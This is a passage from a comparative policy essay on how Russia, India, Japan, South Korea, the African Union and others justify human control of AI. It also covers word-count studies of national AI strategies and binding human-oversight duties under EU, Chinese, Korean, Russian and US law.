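In *Great power identity in Russia's position on autonomous weapons systems* (2022), Anna Nadibaidze, a researcher on military AI, interprets Russian statements at the Geneva weapons talks between 2014 and 2022 as guided by the ideas that the world should have several centers of power and that others should recognize Russia as an equal participant in global affairs. This explanation does not depend on any theory of the person. Historians of Russian foreign policy had described the same wish for recognition long before debates about AI. Putin told schoolchildren in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and added that he did not want anyone to have a monopoly.

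Her evidence concerns weapons, so it does not necessarily explain rules for chatbots, but it fits the international side of civil policy well. In 2024 Putin announced an AI alliance of the BRICS countries, a group that includes Brazil, India and China. The March bill, as summarized by the law firm KKMP (2026), aimed to create a common space of trusted AI technologies among partner countries, led by Russia. The loan applicant's situation does not require Russia to lead other countries, but a government that wants to be one pole of a multipolar world needs its own technology to offer.

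Identity explains less about domestic policy. A wish for equal rank gives no reason to test a chatbot's views on the family, but fear of more protests like those at Bolotnaya in 2011 gives a fairly strong one. The code's language about autonomy and free will also suggests that some Russian drafters have a philosophy of persons. That philosophy had little effect on what legislators made binding in 2026, when they kept the requirements on ownership, location and values but dropped the right to human review.

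The treatment of foreign components favors a simpler explanation. The March bill would have required Russians to do all development and training in Russia, on data sets assembled there. Under the final law, a company can adapt an open Chinese model such as Qwen or DeepSeek and apply for national status, and Denuo's summary mentions no bar on American open models either. If models carry their makers' values, this allows foreign values into the base model and relies on an unwritten test to detect them. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) reports that almost all the major Russian models are based on foreign ones. If so, a strict law would have left the government with hardly any national models whose use it could require.

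## What reasons do India, Japan, South Korea and the African Union give?

Officials in India, Japan, South Korea and the African Union mostly justify human control of AI by appealing to economic development and constitutional ideas of dignity. Outsiders often expect them to draw on older traditions, such as Hindu or Buddhist teaching in India, Shinto in Japan, Confucianism in South Korea and, in Africa, ubuntu, the idea that a person is a person through other people. Some of these traditions appear in official texts. One way to tell whether a tradition supports an argument or only decorates it is to delete the reference and see whether any recommendation loses its support.

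### India: people first, innovation over restraint

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) released the *India AI Governance Guidelines* in November 2025. In them, a committee of experts set out seven principles. Under "People First", humans should have final control over AI systems "as far as possible", and human oversight is essential for accountability. Under "Innovation over Restraint", responsible innovation takes priority over caution, "all other things being equal".

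The two principles clash less than their names suggest, because the committee qualified both. "All other things being equal" makes the preference for innovation a tie-breaker between otherwise equally good policies, so it gives no guidance when the faster policy also harms more people. "As far as possible" allows for cases in which a person cannot keep up, such as high-speed trading, where the committee thinks direct human oversight does not work and recommends circuit breakers and automatic checks. Neither qualification settles the case of a bank that uses software to refuse loans. The bank could employ a reviewer, but that would cost money and slow down lending, and the committee has no rule for weighing the expense and delay against the applicant's interest.

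She would have to rely on existing law. The committee thought India did not need a separate AI law yet, and preferred voluntary measures that regulators might later make compulsory. It also wanted companies to offer complaint channels in several languages. According to Mondaq's *MeitY releases India AI Governance Guidelines with deliberate focus on enabling innovation*, S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, said the government had deliberately avoided prescriptive rules at this stage. That puts the promise of final human control at step two of the commitment scale.

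Government publicists have since made the promise sound firmer, without any new legal duty. PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an explainer from the government's press service, says humans should keep "meaningful control" wherever possible. Four days later, PIB's *PM Narendra Modi’s Human-Centric AI Odyssey* (2026) listed human oversight among principles that Prime Minister Narendra Modi considers non-negotiable.

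The committee calls its principles *sutras*, the Sanskrit word for short authoritative sayings. It adapted them from a report on AI in finance by a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. The recommendations do not depend on the Sanskrit name.

Modi drew on tradition more heavily when he opened the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026. The summit's theme was a Sanskrit motto meaning "welfare for all, happiness of all", and he summed up his policy in the acronym MANAV, the Hindi word for human. The press service called this a "civilisational perspective". But his argument for human control did not draw on tradition. According to PMINDIA's *PM inaugurates India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), the official summary of his speech, Modi compared AI to GPS, which suggests a route and leaves the decision to the driver. The comparison fits people who use AI to make their own choices,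 but not the loan applicant, because the bank makes that decision.

In a second speech that day, Modi quoted the Buddha on right action coming from right understanding. He then cited the paper clip problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous, in which a machine told to make paper clips uses up the world's resources. He concluded, as PMINDIA's *PM’s remarks in Leaders’ Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) summarizes it, that humans must always decide the direction, which follows from the thought experiment but not from the quotation.

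The summit's declaration includes another Sanskrit saying, that the world is one family. The tradition has a clearer role here, since the saying introduces a passage about making AI affordable for every country. But the declaration contains no promise of human oversight or control. Its 92 endorsers include the United States, China, Russia and the EU (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). Officials use India's classical sayings to support sharing AI more than controlling it.

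An Indian idea more important to the guidelines' reasoning appears in their preface, where the government's principal scientific adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, wrote that AI's benefits must reach "the last citizen". The phrase recalls *antyodaya*, the uplift of the last person, a goal that Gandhi's followers shared with Deendayal Upadhyaya, the main thinker of the party that preceded Modi's. This idea adds a moral reason to the economic ones of growth and competitiveness for spreading AI quickly to farmers and rural clinics, and so for preferring innovation over restraint.

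Gandhi's own version of the idea would also support human control, though the committee did not take it that far. In a note from the end of his life, he advised anyone in doubt to picture the poorest person they had seen and ask whether the planned step would restore to that person "a control over his own life and destiny". By that test, a loan program that reaches millions of villagers still fails a woman who is refused a loan and cannot get anyone to reconsider.

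### Japan: dignity, labor shortages and trust

Japan's government adopted its main ethical text on AI, the Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, in March 2019, a month before the EU's expert group finished its guidelines. A council of 25 people, including some from Sony, Toyota, Hitachi and NEC, drafted the text. Its three basic values are, in order, dignity, diversity and sustainability.

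The council thought dignity was threatened when people depended on AI too much, or when somebody used AI to control their behavior in the name of efficiency. European lawyers worry more that a machine will judge a person as an object. The council described AI as a tool and wrote that people must judge and decide for themselves how to use it. Its main remedy was education, from early childhood to retraining for the elderly. A loan applicant would get an explanation and perhaps a chance for dialogue, but the council did not propose a right to a human reviewer.

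This reasoning draws on Japan's postwar constitution, which American occupation officials largely drafted and which took effect in 1947. It requires respect for people as individuals and mentions "individual dignity" in its article on the family. The council wrote that AI must not infringe the rights the constitution guarantees, and Japan's cabinet used the phrase "individual dignity" again in its AI plans of 2025 and 2026. These references give the council a reason to reject uses of AI that are efficient but manipulative.

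Economic reasons came first in the law that followed, which parliament approved in May 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* calls it an "innovation-first" blueprint. Under Article 1, its purpose is to improve people's lives and develop the economy soundly. The act has no penalties for companies that misuse AI.

The cabinet's first plan under the act, the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), came closest to a cultural argument. Ministers promised to recreate in AI the "trustworthiness" that Japanese society had long cultivated and that the world admired. They wanted companies to record the experience of Japanese workplaces as data and train AI on it. This appeal to tradition gives the government a reason to invest in industrial data but does not address who may overrule the resulting system.

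In *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office of Japan, 2026), ministers no longer thought of AI only as a tool. They wrote that it was becoming able to make and carry out decisions for organizations, and they wanted organizations to redesign their decision-making around it. Their main reason was a shortage of workers in an aging country. The plan keeps the aim of a human-centered society and lists accountability for decisions among the things that humans should contribute. In 2019 the aim was for people to make the decisions. The newer aim is weaker, because a person can remain accountable for a decision that software made.

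### Does Shinto put Japan at ease with machines?

Many writers would explain the Japanese idea of working alongside AI by religion. They argue that Shinto finds *kami*, or spirits, in mountains, trees and sometimes objects, so Japanese people draw no sharp line between persons and things. On this view, a clever machine does not threaten anyone's rank, and Japan has less need than the West to insist on human control. The roboticist Masahiro Mori's *The Buddha in the Robot* (1974) makes a Buddhist version of the case, attributing buddha-nature to robots. In a 2018 essay for *Wired*, the investor Joi Ito traced Western fear of robots to monotheism and Japanese ease with them to Shinto.

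Some evidence supports this view. A Buddhist temple near Tokyo has held funerals for Aibo, Sony's robot dog. In 2017 Japan's main association of AI researchers adopted ethical guidelines. Under the last article, an AI must follow the same rules as the association's human members to become a member, or quasi-member, of society. The EU's expert group seems unlikely to have written such an article.

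But surveys have not found the attitude that the argument depends on. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues (2007) surveyed 467 people in seven countries about negative feelings toward robots. Americans were the least negative, and Japanese participants were not especially positive. About half of the participants came through a website for Aibo fans, so the survey is weak evidence about whole populations. Karl MacDorman and colleagues (2009) compared staff at an American and a Japanese university, using reaction times to measure associations people might not admit to. The Japanese staff had far more experience with robots, but both groups associated pleasant things more with humans than with robots, and weapons more with robots than with humans.

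Japan's government has not found the public at ease with AI either. In the 2025 plan, ministers complained that people did not yet use AI actively in daily life and work, acknowledged public anxiety, and urged every generation to try it. Slow adoption can have many causes, and comfort with robot dogs may not extend to chatbots. Still, if religion had prepared the Japanese for thinking machines, they would presumably need less encouragement to use AI.

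The robotics researcher Selma Šabanović (2014) attributes the claim's popularity to Japanese roboticists, who select from the country's traditions and present their machines as a natural continuation of them. The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson, in *Robo Sapiens Japanicus* (2018), points to politics, since some policymakers preferred robots to immigrants as a way to care for an aging population. Both explanations could be true even if ordinary Japanese people don't see spirits in software.

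The argument also has a logical gap, because respect for objects does not settle who has the final say. Japanese tailors hold memorial services for broken needles without giving them any authority over decisions. The 2019 council mentioned neither Shinto nor animism, and it kept decisions with people.

### South Korea: dignity next to competitiveness

South Korea's parliament passed a framework act on AI in December 2024, and it took effect on January 22, 2026. Under its first article, the act aims to protect people's rights, interests and dignity, improve their lives and strengthen national competitiveness. Under its principles, people affected by AI should be able to get a clear explanation of the main criteria behind a result, as far as is technically and reasonably possible, and the state should respect the creativity of AI companies. The act requires human oversight for "high-impact"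 uses, such as loan screening.

South Korea's reasoning about dignity is older than the act and closely resembles Kant's. The science ministry's ethical standards, published in December 2020, state that humans have a value that cannot be exchanged for machines and that technology is a means to human ends. South Korea did not need to borrow this reasoning from European AI policy, because its constitution has guaranteed human worth and dignity since 1962 and its Constitutional Court, which is similar to Germany's, has applied that guarantee since 1988. Confucian ideas about the duties of officials could also support a right to be heard, but the drafters did not use them.

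It is harder to tell whether dignity is the reason for these duties, because trust could justify them too. The act's full title mentions both developing AI and establishing trust, and a government that wants people to use AI has a commercial reason to make banks explain their decisions. Recent scandals probably influenced the act too. In January 2021 a Seoul company withdrew its chatbot Iruda after it insulted minorities, and it emerged that the company had trained it on people's private messages. In 2024 a wave of sexual deepfakes, many of schoolgirls, caused public outrage a few months before parliament voted on the act.

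Comparing South Korea with Japan weakens any cultural explanation. Both countries have Confucian and Buddhist histories, constitutions that protect dignity, aging populations and strong robotics industries. In early 2025 GIGA still grouped them together as cautious countries that favored comprehensive rules, but noted that Japan was moving toward a mix of European and American approaches. South Korea then introduced binding duties, while Japan passed a law without penalties.

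### The African Union and ubuntu

The 55-member African Union (AU) endorsed its Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. The strategy presents AI as a way to reach the AU's development goals for 2063. Its guiding principles include "local first", people-centered AI, and human rights and dignity. It is a plan for governments to carry out and is at step two of the scale.

In this strategy, keeping humans in charge partly means keeping Africans, as a people, in charge. Africans depend heavily on AI from abroad. According to GIGA, teachers and farmers use the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which developers can adapt to African languages, and Chinese exports have also gone into Zimbabwe's surveillance systems. African governments therefore have reason to want control over suppliers, though Zimbabweans may worry more about their own government.

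The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, adopted in 1981, supports this concern on both levels. It protects the dignity of individuals and gives peoples a right to development and to freedom from domination by another people. This tradition grew out of the struggle against colonial rule, and it makes the strategy's demand for African data and African languages more than ordinary industrial policy.

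Ubuntu plays a much smaller part in the African Union's reasoning. The word comes from the Nguni languages of southern Africa, and its meaning is expressed in the Zulu saying "a person is a person through other persons." In a 2021 resolution, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights named ubuntu among the African values that writers of global AI rules should consider. But the main recommendations of the AU's AI strategy, on skills, infrastructure, data and risk, do not depend on it. Neither does the AU's binding text on automated decisions, a 2014 convention on cybersecurity and personal data that has been in force since 2023 for the states that ratified it. The convention restricts solely automated decisions in words close to those of the EU's 1995 directive.

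Ubuntu could play a larger part in official reasoning about AI, as it already has in court. When South Africa's Constitutional Court abolished the death penalty in 1995, several judges relied on ubuntu to explain why even a murderer remains part of the community. In *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), the computer scientist Sabelo Mhlambi applies ubuntu to AI, arguing that engineers inherited a Western picture of the person as a solitary reasoner and that a picture based on relationships would expose harms they overlook.

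For a follower of Kant, the bank wrongs the loan applicant by treating her as an object. On an ubuntu view, it also damages relations between lenders and everyone in a district the software marks down, so her neighbors should have a say in how the bank uses the software. Giving them a say addresses a weakness of Article 22 of the GDPR, which helps one applicant at a time. It is also risky, because a community can treat an unpopular member as harshly as a bank can. Some African philosophers reject the revival of ubuntu altogether. In *The End of Ubuntu* (2013), Bernard Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi call it an elite project and argue that the village life that once gave ubuntu meaning has largely gone.

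### One country is not one culture

Scholars who compare ethics across cultures would object to several of the labels in this debate. Ubuntu is a southern African idea, and Egyptians or Senegalese have no obvious reason to regard it as theirs. Sanskrit mottos do not represent all Indians equally either. B. R. Ambedkar, who led the drafting of India's constitution, was born into a caste that Hindus treated as untouchable, and in 1927 he publicly burned a Sanskrit law book that justified such treatment.

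In *Human Rights and Asian Values*, the economist Amartya Sen (1997) argued against leaders who claimed that Asians cared more for order than for freedom. Sen found defenders of tolerance and defenders of strict obedience in both Asian and Western traditions. The philosopher Uma Narayan uses the term cultural essentialism for the mistake of treating a culture as sealed off and unchanging, and forgetting that someone, usually someone powerful, chose what counts as part of it.

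The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong (2020) warns that governments can use cultural difference as an excuse for rejecting limits on AI based on human rights. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2020) worry about the opposite error, outsiders assuming that East and West disagree so deeply that cooperation is pointless. They argue that misunderstanding often causes more trouble than real disagreement, and that governments can agree on practical rules while giving different reasons for them.

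## Do official AI documents differ by ideology when their words are counted?

Researchers who have counted principles, words and themes in official AI documents since 2019 find that officials in Brussels, Washington and Beijing use some of the same key words in different ways. But other countries' strategies do not sort neatly into European, American and Chinese groups. Counting is somewhat less open to bias than quoting, since quotations can be chosen to suggest either deep disagreement or easy agreement between governments.

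### The first counts

In *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), Anna Jobin and colleagues at ETH Zurich coded 84 documents by hand. Transparency appeared in 73, and no principle appeared in all 84. Human control was not one of their eleven categories. The closest category, freedom and autonomy, appeared in 34 documents, and dignity appeared in only 13. Fewer than a quarter of the documents came from government agencies. The researchers read only five European languages, so their count is a poor guide to China.

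Jessica Fjeld's team at Harvard compared 36 documents that set out AI principles (Berkman Klein Center, 2020). The Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic lists the eight themes the team found, one of which is human control of technology. That theme appeared in 69 percent of the documents, compared with 97 percent for privacy and 100 percent for fairness. It covered both a right to have a person review a decision and vague assurances that people would stay in control. The documents came from companies and coalitions as well as governments.

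Shackelford, Asare and colleagues (2022), in *Should We Trust a Black Box to Safeguard Human Rights?*, looked only at governments. They used a program to count keywords in 27 national strategies under seven headings, including human-centered design, and treated frequency as a rough proxy for each government's priorities. They concluded that states were converging, mainly on public benefit, and differed most on privacy.

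The study's most frequent privacy keyword was "private", but it usually came from phrases such as "private sector". The researchers noticed this and also removed "responsible AI" from another list because it produced too many false matches. Counting "control" to find references to human control would need the same checking, since the word also appears in "quality control" and "export control".

### American and Chinese vocabulary

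In *Artificial Intelligence with American Values and Chinese Characteristics* (2022), Emmie Hine and Luciano Floridi compared 16 American documents from three administrations with Chinese national and local plans. They scored a word higher the more often it appeared in a document, and lower the more documents in the set contained it. In the simplest version of the formula, a word that appears in every document scores zero. The method is good at finding what makes a document distinctive, but it can miss a promise common to all the documents, such as keeping humans in charge.

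Seven words were among the 20 highest-scoring in at least three-quarters of the Chinese national documents, and no word recurred that often in the American ones. Hine and Floridi took this as a sign of a more consistent Chinese focus. But there were only four Chinese national documents, so a word had to recur in just three of them to meet that threshold, compared with twelve of the American documents.

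Hine and Floridi's evidence on rivalry is stronger. A US federal commission on AI and national security mentioned China 205 times in its 2021 report. Only one Chinese national document mentioned the United States, and most of its eight mentions were alongside the EU or Japan. They also found that words such as "American" and "leadership" became significantly more common when Trump's officials revised an Obama-era research plan.

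Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, studied which words occur near "safety" in EU, American and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025, analyzing the Chinese texts in the original language. They moved a 15-term window along each text, recorded which terms appeared in it together, and scored each pair. A score of 0 means two terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 means they always appear together.

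| Texts | Term most closely tied to "safety" | Score | Windows containing that term | Implied uses of the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Health | 0.52 | 975 | At least 65 |
| United States | Robustness | 0.38 | 15 | 1 |
| China | Stability | 0.24 | 135 | At least 9 |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments regulate different things under the same name. In their account, the EU certifies a product, the United States tries to make a system reliable, and China keeps a service from disturbing social order. They think this explains why agreeing on principles has led to so little agreement on rules.

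The last column of the table, calculated from the published window counts, shows much stronger evidence for the European result than for the American one. Because the windows overlap, each use of a term normally falls into 15 of them. "Robustness" appears in exactly 15 windows, so the American result seems to depend on a single use of the word.

Guo and Zhang's sample also mixes an EU statute, an American executive order that Trump has since revoked, and a Chinese diplomatic initiative, so some of the differences may come from the type of document. Still, the Chinese result fits what Chinese officials have written elsewhere about security and social order.

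### Sorting 56 national strategies

Other researchers score whole documents on several themes and let a program group the similar ones. One common procedure starts by joining the two closest documents. Here are three invented countries, with invented scores from 0 to 10:

| Invented country | Regulation | Growth | Public services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Borland | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| Corvia | 3 | 8 | 8 |

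To find the distance between two countries, the program squares the difference on each theme, adds the squares and takes the square root. On regulation and growth alone, Arden and Borland are √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.2 apart, Borland and Corvia are √(3² + 4²) = 5 apart, and Arden and Corvia are about 7.1 apart. The program therefore joins Arden and Borland, the closest pair, replaces them with their average, and repeats the process with that average and the remaining countries.

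If the researcher adds public services to the count, the distance between Arden and Borland rises to about 8.3, while Borland and Corvia are only about 5.1 apart. Borland is now grouped with Corvia, although the strategies themselves have not changed.

Antoine and Chalmers, in *How countries write their AI futures*, applied clustering to the most recent strategies of 56 countries in 2026. They run x.Machina, an open database of AI policies. They scored each text on ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate, by its content rather than by keywords, and got four clusters:

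- A cluster that balances themes but leans toward ethics and regulation includes France, Germany, Canada, South Korea and Saudi Arabia.
- A growth-oriented cluster includes the United States, Britain, Brazil, Bangladesh, Italy and Sweden.
- A cluster with more weight on the economy and public services includes China, India, Japan, Estonia and Singapore.
- A small cluster whose strategies treat all eight themes lightly includes Finland, Malawi and the United Arab Emirates.

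Sweden is grouped with the United States and India with China, which would not be expected if the American, European and Chinese blocs shaped national strategies. Antoine and Chalmers argue that these familiar labels confuse how a government wants to regulate AI with what it wants AI to achieve.

This result is a good reason not to guess a country's priorities from its bloc. It is weaker evidence against Bradford's three models, because they describe regulation. EU members make most of their AI law together in Brussels, so a Swedish minister can write a strategy about growth without rejecting the rights in EU law. Human control was not one of the eight themes, so two countries in the same cluster may hold opposite views on it.

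The choice of themes probably matters in real studies too. Researchers sorted 31 strategies from 2017 to 2021 under "development", "control" and "promotion". Most EU members fell under "control", which meant ethics, regulation, data and national security. That looks more like a European bloc than an ideological one. China was grouped with Japan and South Korea, and India and Saudi Arabia with the United States, which does not match political ideology either.

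J. P. Singh's team at George Mason University studied policies from more than 70 countries, with funding from the US Defense Department. *Unpacking the ‘AI wardrobe’* describes four regional clusters: the EU; East Asia; the English-speaking and Commonwealth countries; and Spain, Portugal and Latin America. Language and colonial history seem to explain some of these clusters better than ideology does.

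The same team found that the American, Japanese and Chinese national strategies shared a main topic, scientific and technical capability. When the researchers added documents from ministries and agencies, the Chinese texts separated from the American and Japanese ones, which gave more space to consulting the public. Differences between political systems may therefore be clearer in working documents than in national strategies. However, consulting citizens about AI policy does not commit a government to letting a person overrule a machine.

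### Is everyone moving toward sovereignty?

In *Competition of regulatory paradigms in the field of AI* (2026), Ramich, Potemkina and Demina of RUDN University in Moscow argue that geopolitical rivalry is pushing every regulatory model toward sovereignty and away from ethics, human rights and markets. They counted keywords in American, EU and Chinese documents from 2017 to 2025, and in texts from two international organizations. They did not include Russian documents.

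Ramich and colleagues found that "trustworthy" appeared 127 times in the EU expert group's 2019 guidelines but only 12 times in the Commission's two AI plans of 2025. "Ethical" fell from 91 to 7, while "technological sovereignty" or "digital sovereignty" rose from none to 10. The shift is real, but the counts exaggerate it because they compare a text written to define trustworthy AI with plans for computing centers and industry. Ramich and colleagues also found no mention of "human rights" in the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act. EU lawyers usually write "fundamental rights" instead, and Guo and Zhang found that phrase among the best-connected terms in the European texts.

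The evidence for the United States and China is weaker. Ramich and colleagues did not count "sovereignty" in either country's documents. They treat "control" as a mark of the Chinese model, but its count fell from 30 in China's 2017 plan to 3 in a 2025 policy document, and "national security" fell from 8 to 1. They did not adjust for document length, so these falls may mean little. In the American texts, "human rights" fell from 9 mentions in the 2022 Blueprint to none in the 2025 Action Plan, but a change of president explains that at least as well as a worldwide trend does.

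### The problem of official translations

Most of these researchers need texts in one language. Shackelford and colleagues used English versions, or official translations where the government had not written in English. The researchers who sorted 31 strategies left out seven countries, including Brazil, Italy and Poland, because they could not find an English text. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025) covers six Gulf monarchies. Its researchers paid professionals to translate the Arabic strategies, then had the English translated back into Arabic to check it. They also built a glossary of AI terms in both languages.

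Translating a document back into its original language catches mistakes, but the problem with an official translation is often that officials chose the English word deliberately. DigiChina's translation of the 2019 principles renders *renlei quanyi* as "human rights," but the official English version of the 2023 Initiative does not, so a program searching for "human rights" would miss the term there.

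Counting words in English also makes "people-centered" and "human-centric" look like rival ideas. Chinese documents usually use *yiren weiben* for both, so a count in Chinese would hide the difference between them.

Another problem is that *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese text will seem to merge the two whatever its author intended, while an English writer has to pick one. Guo and Zhang avoided English translations by building a dictionary of more than 200 Chinese policy terms. But someone still had to decide which Chinese term matched which English one, and much of the dispute about human control is over how to match those terms.

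### Copying, drafting and foreign readers

Officials can use similar wording without holding similar beliefs. Hine and Floridi found more than 400 close matches between Chinese local plans and a single national action plan, using software that flagged passages at least 70 percent alike. Shenzhen and Nansha had copied a section on health research outright. Hine and Floridi suspect that some local officials were showing loyalty without much commitment to the plan.

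Governments also borrow from abroad. Singh's team noticed that some Latin American plans adopted the broad objectives, or *ejes*, of Spain's plan, and saw several Spanish officials at a regional AI forum with Latin American officials. If a small country copies a promise of human oversight from a richer one, their word counts will look similar on that point even if the small country's ministry never discussed what keeping the promise would require.

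Researchers rarely see how officials choose their words. For *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026) observed three committees drafting AI strategies over six months, interviewed three people, and analyzed 22 European strategies. They report that drafters chose their rhetoric deliberately, for both the general public and policymakers. The strategies link AI to national identity, then contrast the fear of falling behind with the hope of leading, which makes action seem urgent.

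This is the closest evidence on how drafters work, but it comes from only a few people, all in Europe, and Bucher and colleagues did not measure whether readers were persuaded. It still suggests caution about *How National Narratives Drive AI Policy* (2026), which argues that different national narratives produce conflicting policies. A committee may instead choose a narrative to win support for a policy that ministers have already decided on.

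Some of the intended readers of official AI documents are foreign. Singh's team describes national plans as signals to other governments as well as to people at home, and the official English version of a Chinese initiative is plainly for outsiders. The choice of document therefore matters. To place the United States on their map, Antoine and Chalmers used the 2025 Action Plan, and they say the White House's March 2026 legislative recommendations would put the country elsewhere.

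Even an accurate word count does not distinguish binding law from nonbinding statements. A search for "human oversight" counts a mention in the EU expert group's advisory guidelines the same as one in the binding Article 14 of the AI Act.

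## Which governments have made human oversight a legal duty?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, is binding law, but companies don't have to comply with it yet. Colorado has adopted a right to human review that takes effect in 2027. South Korea's duty of human oversight applies now, though its government has postponed fines. Older privacy laws in Europe, China and Russia already let people object to decisions made about them by software alone, and Europe has the best-documented record of penalties.

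### What European law requires, and when

Article 14 places duties mainly on suppliers, who must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*, official online text as amended in July 2026). Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. Suppliers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

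The European Commission's *Article 26* places the matching duty on the organization that uses the system. A bank, for example, must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must tell a loan applicant that a high-risk system is involved in her case. But neither article requires anyone to read her application. The bank can organize its staff as it chooses, so a trained officer who watches thousands of scores at once might satisfy both.

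The rule is stricter for software that identifies people remotely by face or other bodily features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Legislators allowed exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum wherever EU or national law treats the double check as disproportionate. In these fields, a false match can cause someone to lose their liberty.

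Under Article 99 of the Act, a supplier or user that breaks these duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms, the limit is the lower of the two. Each member state decides how far regulators may fine its public bodies, so a welfare office could face a heavy fine in one country and none in another.

These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. The European Union's Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect six days earlier and postponed them. The new date is December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, credit and welfare, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The legislators explained that technical standards and national regulators were not ready, and that starting anyway would raise costs too much. Neither the standards nor the regulators were ready, but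 governments had caused the problem with regulators themselves by appointing them late.

A system already on the market by the relevant date, including new copies of the same model, is exempt from the duties until its supplier significantly changes the design. A bank could therefore buy scoring software in November 2027 and use it for years without an Article 14 overseer, and the supplier would have a reason not to improve the design. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030. The Omnibus also weakened a general duty to train staff about AI. Employers must now support their employees' understanding but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

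Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since May 2018, and judges and regulators have enforced it. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam ruled that Uber's dismissals of several drivers for alleged fraud were automated. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found their part was little more than symbolic. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a finance company almost €500,000 after software refused credit cards to customers with good records and the company failed to explain the refusals properly. The maximum fine for violating people's rights under the GDPR is €20 million or 4 percent of turnover, more than for a breach of Article 14 of the AI Act.

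### China's rules and guidelines

China has a rule much like Article 22 of the GDPR. Under Article 24 of its Personal Information Protection Law, a person significantly affected by an automated decision can demand an explanation and refuse to let software alone decide. *China AI Note*, an overview by the Beijing lawyer Duan, lists the law among the binding rules in force. A company that commits a serious breach can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of its yearly turnover.

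China's rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, require human intervention to protect public order. Platforms must set up a mechanism for people to intervene, in effect as editors who correct the algorithm, and must actively show content that fits "mainstream values" on home pages, trending lists and pop-ups. They must also let users switch off personalized recommendations and give them a way to complain. Fines run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, which is trivial for a large platform, but regulators can also suspend a service's updates.

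China's 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to train the people who label data, check samples of their work, and stop a model from producing illegal content, but they don't require anyone to read an answer before the user sees it. Regulators came closer to requiring human intervention in their rules on chatbots that act as a friend or partner. Their December 2025 draft called for a human operator to take over the conversation when a user seemed likely to attempt suicide. The final version, issued in April 2026 and in effect since July 15, softened the draft overall but tightened protection for children, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026).

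China gave its judges a stricter instruction in December 2022, when the Supreme People's Court told courts that AI may not replace a judge's decision, however far the technology advances. Judges may use AI results only for reference, may stop using a tool at any time, and remain responsible for their rulings. The instruction is internal to the court system, at step three of the commitment scale, and gives no special remedy to a litigant who suspects that a judge copied an AI draft.

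The State Council of China announced that three agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued guidelines in May 2026 on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. According to PolicyCN's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, the guidelines divide an agent's decisions into those only the user may make, those the agent may make with the user's authorization, and those it may make alone. The agent may not exceed its authorization, and the user keeps the right to know and the final decision. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, likens this to European discussions of meaningful human control.

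The guidelines bring the individual user back into Chinese policy after several years of responsibility shifting toward companies and the state. But they have no more legal force than the 2021 ethical norms. The agencies encourage industry self-regulation and credit ratings for companies, and support mandatory standards in fields such as health care and transport. It is also hard to tell what a final decision means when an agent makes hundreds of small choices. Someone who authorizes an agent to book a trip has decided to travel, but may never learn that it bought a nonrefundable ticket.

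### South Korea and Russia

South Korea's framework act on AI, in force since January, classifies software that helps public bodies decide who qualifies for a service as "high-impact", along with loan-screening software. Companies that offer such systems must have people manage and supervise them, prepare a risk plan, and keep records. If a company fails to provide this oversight, the science ministry must first order a correction, and can fine the company up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) if it ignores the order. The ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

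Since March 2024, South Koreans have had a separate right to refuse fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The privacy law that grants this right excludes automated decisions by government agencies, which fall under a 2021 statute on public administration. That statute lets an agency fully automate a decision only if an act of parliament allows it and the decision involves no discretion. The ban on automating discretionary decisions applies whether or not a citizen asks for a person, whereas most of the other rules compared here offer one after the machine has decided.

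Russia still relies on Article 16 of its 2006 personal data law. Even where the article permits a solely automated decision, the organization must explain how it reached the decision, let the person affected object, and answer the objection within thirty days.

### American memoranda and state laws

The US federal government requires human oversight of its own AI systems through a memorandum. In March 2024, Biden's budget office told agencies to let people opt out of AI systems that affected their rights and deal with a human instead, where practicable. Trump's replacement of April 2025 kept oversight and appeals but dropped the opt-out. It also requires training for the operators of "high-impact" systems, and gave agencies a year to comply or stop using them. An agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers, citizens cannot sue under the memorandum, and national security systems are exempt.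 Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI but kept much of the memorandum's text, which suggests that officials of both parties find it useful to have someone answer for the government's own decisions.

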